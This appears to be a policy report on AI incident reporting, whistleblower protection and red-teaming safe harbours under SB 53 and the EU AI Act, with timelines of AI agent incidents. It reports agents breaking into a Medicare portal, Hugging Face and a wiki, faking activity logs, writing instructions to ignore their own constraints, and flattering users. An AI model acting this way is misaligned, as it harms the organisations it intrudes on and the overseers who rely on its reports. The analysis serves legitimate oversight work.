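Both laws require reports to public authorities, but neither requires an AI company to tell the organisations its agents have harmed, which is a serious omission for third-party harm. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it. A hacked business often has to notify the people whose data it has lost, and KQED contrasts California's data breach rules with the lack of any compulsory public disclosure for AI companies whose models do the hacking.

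A duty to notify victims would be simpler in some ways than a duty to report incidents. The company would have to decide only whether its agent had done something on another organisation's system without permission, not whether the harm was serious. The victim could then check its own records, which might show damage that the company cannot see. OpenAI was already notifying affected parties in September, so companies can do this once they have identified those parties.

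The hard part is deciding what a website's owner has allowed. Anyone may edit an open wiki, and agents visit many public pages for ordinary reasons, so a duty to report every unexpected visit would send small organisations too many notices. A narrower trigger could cover bypassed access controls, attempted exploits and large amounts of automated posting. It would have covered the cases involving Hugging Face and the wiki, Anthropic's three incidents, and RubyGems if the researchers are right about what the agents attempted there. It would still depend on the company noticing what its agents had done.

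## Reports from employees and outside researchers

Under both the EU AI Act and SB 53, the company first decides whether an event is reportable. If it decides the event is not, it files nothing, and officials may never learn about the decision. Employees who have seen the internal records can challenge that decision, and so can outside researchers who have tested the product or found traces of what it did. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters wrote that a Stanford University group had found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents.

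Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

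### What SB 53 lets employees report

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or from preventing those disclosures by contract or company rule. Under the text in AGORA, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and reporting.

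SB 53 protects employees who report violations even when the risk falls below the catastrophic threshold. Sayidali and colleagues write that the threshold applies to all safety disclosures, but it applies only to warnings about danger. An employee who knows that the company concealed a critical safety incident, or broke its own safety framework, can tell the attorney general without having to argue that more than 50 people might die.

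The protection also covers reasonable mistakes. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether SB 53 required a report. If a safety employee reasonably thought that it did and told the attorney general, the law would protect that employee even if a court later decided that no report was required. The state could then get a second opinion on a judgement that the law otherwise leaves to the developer.

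An employee could also correct a company's misleading summary of the risks from internal use, since hardly anyone outside the company could know what the summary left out.

The takeover of DseWiki, the German programmers' site, was probably not a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would not have broken SB 53's reporting rules by staying quiet. An employee who wanted to report it in June 2026 would have had to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older provision that protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of the law. Some of the agents had tried to exploit security flaws in the site, so an employee could perhaps have suspected a computer crime. An employee who suspected no breach and merely thought the public ought to know would have had no protection.

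SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The list leaves out journalists and, more surprisingly, Cal OES, the agency that receives the companies' incident reports. Section 1102.5 should cover an employee who tells Cal OES about a suspected violation, but not one who warns it about a danger that doesn't break the law.

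Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report.

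This could help when information stays with the wrong staff, as it may have done after the wiki takeover, because a report would at least tell the directors about the event. But the company investigates itself, and anonymity gives little protection when only a few people knew the facts. If a dozen employees had read a conversation, their managers could probably guess who had reported it.

### Who counts as a covered employee

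SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition clearly includes someone who tests models for weapons knowledge or guards their weights. It probably excludes a salesperson who hears about a theft of weights from a colleague. A programmer who maintains the monitoring software for agents might or might not be covered, and would have to guess which before reporting a concern.

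The definition became narrower late in the legislative process. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, supporters removed contractors, among other changes, to address opposition. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) faults late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) notes that the law also does not cover consultants and external auditors.

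SB 53 leaves out contractors, which matters most for harms that occur in private conversations. Two users allege in a lawsuit that outside companies review ChatGPT conversations. If they are right, SB 53 does not protect some of the people most likely to see a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager. Section 1102.5 may protect some of them against their own employer, but only if they report a suspected breach of the law.

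Luskin also objects that whistleblowers would have to show more than a good-faith belief, and that the law's limiting phrases invite long and expensive lawsuits. The second objection is stronger. Reasonable cause is an ordinary standard that does not require proof, but employees must apply it to a definition of catastrophic risk that lawyers could dispute for years. She also finds it unclear whether the law means California's attorney general or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because the attorney general must send the state Legislature an annual summary of the employees' reports, starting in 2027.

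### The European channels

The AI Office offers three channels of its own, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes:

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a model provider, or to a provider of AI systems that the Office supervises | Suspected violations and dangers to rights, health or public trust | Yes |
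| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office supervises, but not the duties on model providers | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build on someone else's model | The duties on model providers, including incident reporting | No |

The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to more people than SB 53 protects, since engineers, contractors and compliance staff can all use it. They can write in any EU language through a secure inbox and answer the Office's questions anonymously. The Office could therefore ask for dates and model names, which anonymous tips often lack.

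Outsiders are in a worse position. The moderator of DseWiki could not use the downstream channel, and could not use the complaints tool because it does not cover the duty to report incidents involving a model. The same exclusion would have applied to the researchers who exposed the takeover, so they had no formal way to complain that OpenAI had failed to report it.

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to reports of AI Act infringements since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true. They may report breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal them. If an employee shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that the harm was unconnected to the report.

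The Directive also protects some people who go to the press, but SB 53 does not. They normally qualify only if they first reported to an authority such as the AI Office and got no appropriate response in time, or if they reasonably believed that the public faced an imminent or obvious danger.

The Directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, so a danger that breaks no rule usually falls outside it. It also works through the national laws of the member states. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract could send a report to the AI Office but would probably have no European court to turn to after being fired. The tool's anonymity protects most staff of the American AI companies more than the Directive does.

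### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in the American AI industry, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect reports of violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, and security lapses that might let others steal AI technology. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

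Its main advantage over SB 53 is that it protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. They imagine an employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and told a government agency. It is unclear whether current law would protect that person, because most American whistleblower laws cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

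The standard would suit hazardous harm well, since the danger from expert help with a nerve agent is both substantial and specific. It fits cumulative harm less well. If an employee found that a companion chatbot slightly raised the risk of depression among 10 million users, the danger would be substantial, but the company could argue that it was not specific because nobody could name a victim. Legal 500 gives chatbots that encourage delusions as an example of why the law matters, so at least some commentators expect the law to help with ordinary chatbot harms.

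Congress has not passed the bill. Twenty-two organisations urged the chair of the responsible committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and that bill was still pending in early November.

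Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, and the dispute reported in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* was over chip exports. If the protections do not pass before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to start again, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Their bill's bipartisan support should help, but Grassley will lose the power to set the Judiciary Committee's agenda.

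### What deters outside researchers

The chemist who found a way past a chatbot's weapons safeguards would have had to break the rules, because most AI companies' terms of service forbid users to get around safeguards or ask for dangerous material. The company's software can't easily distinguish a researcher testing those safeguards from someone who wants to make a weapon.

The most likely consequence for an outside researcher is losing their account. The artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film frames, and the company banned him after he publicised his first results. The film studios, a third party, had an obvious interest in his findings. A ban may only inconvenience a hobbyist, but it can end a study that depends on repeated access to one model.

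Criminal prosecution is a more remote risk, but a frightening one. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly, holding that a police officer who was entitled to use a database did not break the law by looking something up for a bribe. The court left open whether a contract alone, such as terms of service, can limit someone's authorised access. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but testing a chatbot for racial bias or bad advice on suicide may not count as security research.

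Copyright law also forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office to exempt tests of AI systems for bias and other harmful output. The office declined in October 2024, largely because the obstacles they described came from the companies' terms and control over accounts rather than from the copyright statute. That reasoning supports the idea that the companies themselves could remove much of the problem.

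### Safe harbour and flaw disclosure

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who do good-faith research in the public interest and follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts for such research.

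The most important condition is that the company should not decide alone who has acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered some legal protection but kept that decision at their "sole discretion". A researcher who embarrassed the company could therefore lose the protection when she needed it.

In March 2025 Longpre and colleagues published a broader plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which adapts the way software companies handle security flaws. A report would travel in four steps:

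1. The researcher follows published rules of engagement, such as not harming real users or exposing their data.
2. She fills in a standard form that identifies the system, describes how to reproduce the flaw, and estimates how serious it is and whom it could affect.
3. The company receives the form through a disclosure programme that accepts many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and protects the researcher with a safe harbour.
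4. A coordinating body passes the report to other companies and organisations that the flaw may affect.

The last step would have made the biggest difference to the chemist's case, because her report reached only one company but could have led several to repair the same weakness. The standard form would help too, because a company that gets a complete report can reproduce the failure sooner.

Companies have adopted parts of these ideas. OpenAI widened its legal promise in 2024 to include academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that its client companies can adopt. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice accept a stronger version for a smaller group. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they admit to test a released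 model, provided the evaluators keep to certain conditions. This protects only invited researchers, so it would not cover the chemist.

Paying people to find flaws has also become more common, sometimes on terms that limit the public benefit. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal method of getting its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Such a programme can find hazardous failures before criminals do, but the company decides whether anyone else learns of them.

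### Which harms each group can see

The table shows what each group is likely to discover, which is separate from whether the law protects the person who reports it.

| Kind of harm | Employees | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Can see it if they read flagged conversations | Can reproduce the flaw, but rarely find the people it hurt |
| Hazardous | Well placed, through tests and logs | Well placed, but at legal risk |
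| Cumulative | Can see it if the company measures it | Can measure the model's tendencies, but not their effects on users |
| Third-party | Can see what an agent did, but not always the damage | Can find public traces, as with the wiki |

Employees saw the private conversations that preceded the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and some wanted to warn the authorities. Even if SB 53 had been in force, it would not have protected an employee who did so, because the danger was to far fewer people than its threshold of 50 and the company's silence broke none of its rules. Section 1102.5 would have protected the employee only if they suspected a breach of the law, and the company's silence may not have been one. A law that protected reports of any specific danger to life would have fitted better.

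Researchers can find the kind of flaw that the Raine case exposed without reading users' conversations. An outside researcher who simulated a distressed teenager over several hundred messages might have found that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened in long dialogues. Those messages would have looked like a crisis or a breach of the rules, so the researcher would have needed a technical safe harbour to finish.

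Cumulative harm is harder for either group to detect, though researchers can detect more of it than one might expect. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for salary advice 10,000 times, half with a woman's name and half with a man's, and individual answers vary by about 10 per cent. She could measure the average difference to within about 0.4 percentage points, so she could easily detect a gap of 1 per cent, which no single user could notice.

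Such bulk testing often breaks a site's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles to look for discrimination on job sites, and an American federal court held that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the hacking statute. The sites could still close the accounts.

A test like that can't detect growing dependence, which develops in people over months. Employees have a large advantage here, since the company may already have measured it. An employee who saw those figures could reveal them, but few laws would protect her, because a small average effect isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and usually isn't something the company must report.

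Events at Meta suggest that such disclosures are valuable and that employees may risk their jobs by making them. Six employees gave information to Congress for a September 2025 hearing on claims that the company had suppressed research on child safety. Four stayed anonymous. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that he wrote to Meta in July 2026 about an allegation that it had fired two of those four after they cooperated with his office. The letter concerns a social media company and the allegation remains unproven, but the case is relevant because outsiders can't do research on large numbers of users themselves.

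### Leaks, attackers and retaliation

More people reporting can mean more copies of dangerous information. California's law limits this risk reasonably well for employees by protecting disclosures to a short list of recipients and exempting the resulting reports from public records requests. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an older state law also requires the attorney general's hotline to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Like a company's report, an employee's warning can leave out the dangerous method.

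Researchers are harder to control because they can publish. In software security, the usual compromise is that they tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period. This works less well for chatbots. A software update can fix a flaw completely, but a safeguard that blocks one wording of a dangerous request may miss another, and competing models may stay vulnerable after the first company has fixed its own. For weapons-related flaws, the researcher could announce the failure but keep the method secret permanently, provided that someone independent could see the method.

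Companies also fear that attackers will call themselves researchers. A legal safe harbour gives attackers little cover, because it protects only people who disclose flaws promptly and harm no real users. It also binds only the company that offers it, so prosecutors can still bring charges, and creating sexual images of children for a test remains illegal.

The technical safe harbour is riskier, because the company has to decide whether to close an account before it knows who is behind it. Leaving a suspicious account open during an investigation would be reckless if it had been requesting help with weapons. A university or other independent body could vet researchers in advance, but this would exclude the hobbyists who find many of the flaws. For them, a fast appeal after a suspension seems better than immunity from suspension.

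The objection about retaliation is the most serious, because legal protection does little for a fired employee who can't enforce it. SB 53's rules on proof are fairly favorable to employees. The employee has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the firing, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. A court can order the company to reinstate the employee while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

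These rules help only the people the law covers. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company says her departure was unrelated to those concerns, and she disputes the reason it gave. A rule that makes the employer prove its case would be useful in such a dispute, but SB 53's version would probably not apply because child safety concerns would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk.

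The other weakness is compensation. Luskin complains that SB 53 provides for lawyers' fees but does not specify back pay or damages. Employees may be able to get these under other Californian laws, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, but they would have to win that argument too. The federal bill would reinstate workers and give them twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). Even that might not make up for lost shares. An employee who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for a year would get $600,000 in back pay, less than a third of the equity that Kokotajlo stood to lose.

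## How complete and how fast reports are, and who sees them

A warning from an employee or a company helps most if it arrives while someone can still act on it. The time between an event and the public's knowledge of it has four parts:

- Noticing delay: the company does not yet know what its system did.
- Filing delay: the company knows, but has not told an official body or the organisation it harmed.
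- Response delay: officials have the report but have not acted on it.
- Publication delay: officials have the report but the public doesn't know.

The response delay and the publication delay both start when the company files, so they can overlap. The deadlines in SB 53 and the EU's rules mainly limit the filing delay, because they run from when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident. A company that took a year to notice an incident and two weeks to report it would meet California's deadline.

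### The Medicare portal, day by day

The best record of all four delays comes from Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare statistics. On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates in them.

The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the incident and at least 29 more to tell anyone, a total of 83 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts one more day because it uses the American date of the break-in, 18 June, and the Australian date of the email.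 KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, but the released documents contradict this.

A legal deadline would have shortened the delay only modestly. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied from 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent it. The EU Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have saved 24 days. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, and it is doubtful that either set of rules covered the incident.

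The email went to an address where members of the public send security tips. Services Australia's staff checked that mailbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on 15 September, the agency confirmed the security hole, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. According to KBIA, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September.

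Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the delay and the manner of the notice. But the email seems to have followed OpenAI's usual practice. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI prefers to use the recipient's own procedure and security mailboxes. That works well for a researcher who has found a bug in someone else's software, but badly when the company's own agent has already exploited the bug, because the recipient then has to search its records for damage as well as fix the bug. A telephone call to the agency's security chief would have saved several days.

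Services Australia's own systems had also failed to detect the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry will examine why. If those systems had detected it, Australia could have known in June without waiting for OpenAI.

### The other incidents in days

The table gives the same four delays in days for the 2026 agent incidents with usable dates and one older case that OpenAI disclosed in September. Several figures are upper or lower limits because the companies have not published the dates they learned of each event.

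| Incident | Noticing | Filing | Response | Publication | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Up to 54 | At least 29 | 5, until the portal went offline | 14 | 97 |
| Hugging Face, ended 13 July | About 7 | About 1 or less | At least 39, until the AI Office's formal requests | About 1 or less | 8 |
| DseWiki, from 11 May | About 41 | At most 78 | Unknown | Unknown | 116 |
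| RubyGems, May | Unknown | No formal EU report by mid-September | None known | None to count from | 103 to 133 |
| File upload by an OpenAI model, October 2025 | Unknown | No report known | None known | None to count from | 320 to 350 |

The noticing figure for DseWiki assumes that OpenAI knew on 21 June, when visitors from its network appeared on the site. If those visitors did not understand what they saw, or did not tell anyone senior, the company noticed later and took less time to file after noticing.

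The Hugging Face case has the shortest delays, but OpenAI deserves only some of the credit. Hugging Face is a technology company that caught the intrusion and announced it, so OpenAI had a public event to match against its own records. The other targets included a government statistics portal and a nearly abandoned wiki, neither of which could catch and announce an intrusion in the same way. OpenAI may also have had earlier signs, since Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, before the period it let outside investigators examine.

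The AI Office's slow response to Hugging Face can be explained by its lack of power to make binding requests before 2 August. It used that power 27 days later.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened, as OpenAI did.

By contrast, OpenAI began to correct the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, two days after finishing the rollout. When users post about a visible fault, the company, the public and any interested official can all learn of it from the same post, which removes most of the delay and leaves only the time taken to respond. Even if the flattery began on the earlier date eWeek gives, the whole episode took about a month, compared with more than three months for the Medicare portal.

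The comparison makes public probing look somewhat better than it is, because nobody can date the chatbot faults that users never noticed. It still shows that, even with a legal deadline of a few days, reports of hidden harm would arrive long after public complaints about visible harm. Companies would have to notice hidden harm sooner, which depends on monitoring. Given these figures, it was sensible for OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53 to concentrate on monitoring.

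### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI acknowledged the wiki takeover on 5 September and promised rules for disclosure within weeks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports. It published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They cover cases in which a model acts against its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

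| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, and may involve outside parties | None |

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Everyone involved in the process works for OpenAI. An appeal may help when a team misjudges a case, but it's much less useful when the leaders themselves don't want to disclose it, as Reuters' reporting on the wiki suggests happened.

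A published report describes what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered it and what it will do next, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI plans to publish reports even before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often saved up several cases to publish together or put them in the documents that accompany a new model.

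For cases on the two faster tracks, OpenAI's framework goes further than SB 53. It covers behaviour that hurt nobody, and the reports go to the public instead of a confidential state portal. Twelve business days is about 16 calendar days, close to California's 15. But OpenAI set these targets itself and can change them. If the clock starts only when staff assign a case to a track, a case could wait for weeks beforehand and still meet its target.

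The slow track weakens the framework most because it takes the cases that involve third parties. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on this track. The Medicare case probably did, since OpenAI published six reports alongside the framework, six days after emailing Services Australia, and none covered the Medicare portal. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of such cases as soon as possible, but gives no date.

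OpenAI has a good reason to hold some of these cases back, since an announcement can lead attackers to a security hole before the owner has closed it. That reason had mostly ceased to apply in the Medicare case by 16 September, because the portal had gone offline the evening before. But the Australian government also wanted to keep the case quiet. On 18 September Garrett McDonald, the security chief at Services Australia, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Harmed organisations may also want to delay out of embarrassment or because a minister wants to make the announcement.

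A fixed deadline for telling the victim privately would avoid this problem, because a private notice doesn't help attackers. The deadline for telling the public could then run from the day the owner fixes the vulnerability.

The six reports also reveal little about how complete OpenAI's disclosures are. IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour* notes the company's warning that they do not cover every known case or show how often models misbehave. In one report, OpenAI identified 27 summaries in which an unreleased model, summarising its own task, had included instructions to disregard its normal constraints. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many summaries OpenAI searched. Another case dates from October 2025, although OpenAI described all six as observed in the previous six months. If both dates are right, the company took more than four months to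 notice that case.

The published targets have still helped outsiders ask about specific incidents. They had been public for less than a month when, on 18 September, a member of the Australian minister's staff read about them in the news and asked whether the Medicare breach fell under the 6-day or the 12-day target, and whether OpenAI was about to publish.

### How much older reporting systems miss

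Nobody can yet calculate what share of AI incidents goes unreported, because there is no independent count to compare with the reports. In medicine, hospitals can make such a count by examining every patient's records for harmful drug reactions, and then check how many of those reactions reached the national reporting system.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies that gave a numerical estimate of under-reporting, whatever their method or setting. It expressed each estimate as the percentage of detected reactions that went unreported. The review found 37 studies from 12 countries, which yielded 43 estimates. The median was 94 per cent, and the middle half ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For serious reactions linked to a particular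 drug, the median was 85 per cent.

Reporting rates vary widely between studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 per cent reached the national programme over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Severity alone evidently does not make people report, and local habits may matter more. Because rates vary so much, 94 per cent is a poor forecast for any particular system.

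Doctors may fail to recognise a drug reaction, or they may recognise it and still not report it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* found evidence of both. Of 132 health professionals who answered a survey, 38 per cent admitted that they had not always reported reactions they suspected. Among the 55 who had never filed a report, 43 said they would have done so if they had ever suspected a reaction. Some of those 43 had probably seen reactions without suspecting the drug.

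In the United States, drug makers must report serious reactions they learn of, but doctors generally report by choice. A company can't report a reaction it never hears about. A chatbot maker may likewise never learn of a user's suicide, since the family may not know about the conversations. For harm of this kind, the drug figures are a reason to expect limited results from a duty on companies alone.

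They are a worse guide to agent incidents. An agent acts on or through the company's own computers and leaves records there, whereas a patient's rash appears in a clinic the drug maker never sees. A handful of AI companies run most of the powerful agents, so a regulator can watch them far more closely than it can watch every doctor. Agent incidents could therefore go unreported much less often than medical ones. The closest thing to an estimate is California's untested allegation that OpenAI had made public at most about a third of its losses of control, but that figure covers publication rather than legally required reports.

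Medical devices are a closer match, because a device maker, like an AI company, is responsible for a product that can malfunction while someone else is using it. Device reporting also has a poor record. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that the Food and Drug Administration heard of fewer than 1 per cent of the device problems that occurred in hospitals. It also found that hospitals were less likely to report more serious problems.

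The American device rules settle two points that the AI laws leave open. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report, and it counts as aware of an event as soon as any of its employees is. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause a death or serious injury. Under similar rules, OpenAI would have counted as aware of what its employees read when they reviewed the alarming ChatGPT account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but it would have had to report this only if the law defined it as a reportable event.

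### What makes people report

Automatic detection has the clearest effect on how complete reports are. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Its first data on driver assistance, published in June 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. The agency cautioned against ranking manufacturers by these counts. Tesla had a very large number of such cars on the road, and its cars send crash data to the company, while other makers might hear of a crash only if the driver complained.

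AI companies face the same distortion. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its old test runs, and a company that had not searched would have had none to report. Regulators who compare companies by the number of incidents they file will penalize the ones that search hardest. Asking each company how many runs it searched, and how, would reduce that risk.

Immunity has worked best in aviation. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misread an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a reporting programme, and in 1976 handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

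NASA removes names and identifying details before anyone else sees a report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now file roughly 100,000 reports a year. Easier electronic filing accounts for part of that number, so the waiver doesn't explain all of it.

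This success carries over only partly to AI. NASA's programme protects an individual from a regulator, and a pilot who reports a near miss was on the aircraft and so has a strong reason to want the danger fixed. Under SB 53 and the AI Act, a company files the report, and the people at risk are usually strangers. Immunity would also be much harder to defend for a company whose agent broke into a hospital's systems than for a pilot who drifted off course. The aviation model suits the company's employees better, because an engineer who carelessly gave an agent too much access is the person most likely to know what went wrong and to fear saying so.

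Penalties have had a more limited role, partly because a regulator must discover that a report is missing before it can punish anyone. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to the road safety regulator. It later paid the regulator a $1.5 million penalty, as well as a $500,000 criminal fine. The regulator already knew about the crash, which made the omission easier to catch than a missing report.

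SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. If a company thought the state had a one-in-twenty chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000. Bad publicity would probably cost it more, but a company that files honestly could also get bad publicity if its report leaked.

A filed report can also mislead. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. Audits are the obvious remedy, since an auditor can compare the report with the underlying records.

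An audit could also produce the independent count of incidents that AI lacks. Suppose an auditor read 20,000 randomly chosen agent runs and found ten attempts to get past someone's access controls. If the company's software had flagged only three of them, it would be missing about 70 per cent of such attempts. Ten cases are too few for a precise figure, but the estimate would still be far more informative than the company's own total. An AI model could do most of the reading, if it didn't tend to miss the same cases as the company's software.

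California took a step towards outside checks on AI in 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November his advisers recommended going further, with wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither signed law requires the developers covered by SB 53 to hire anyone to look for unreported incidents.

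For health professionals, simpler measures may matter more than any of these. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found under-reporting strongly related to what staff knew and felt about the reporting system. OpenAI treated the wiki takeover as a research matter, which suggests that staff at AI companies could have a similar problem.

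### Who sees a report

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to get them from Cal OES. CalMatters reports that Cal OES may share the contents with legislators and the governor, possibly with parts removed. In AGORA's copy of the act, the findings give a different impression of the Legislature's aims, describing "public-facing information sharing" as a key instrument of transparency.

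From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the public with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If a company reported an incident in February 2027, the public might first see it in January 2028, as part of a total.

Anonymity is also hard to provide in such a small industry. Any newspaper reader could have identified "a developer whose agents entered a platform for sharing AI models". To keep developers anonymous, Cal OES would have to make its descriptions too vague to be useful. The aviation programme avoids this problem because each pilot is one of hundreds of thousands.

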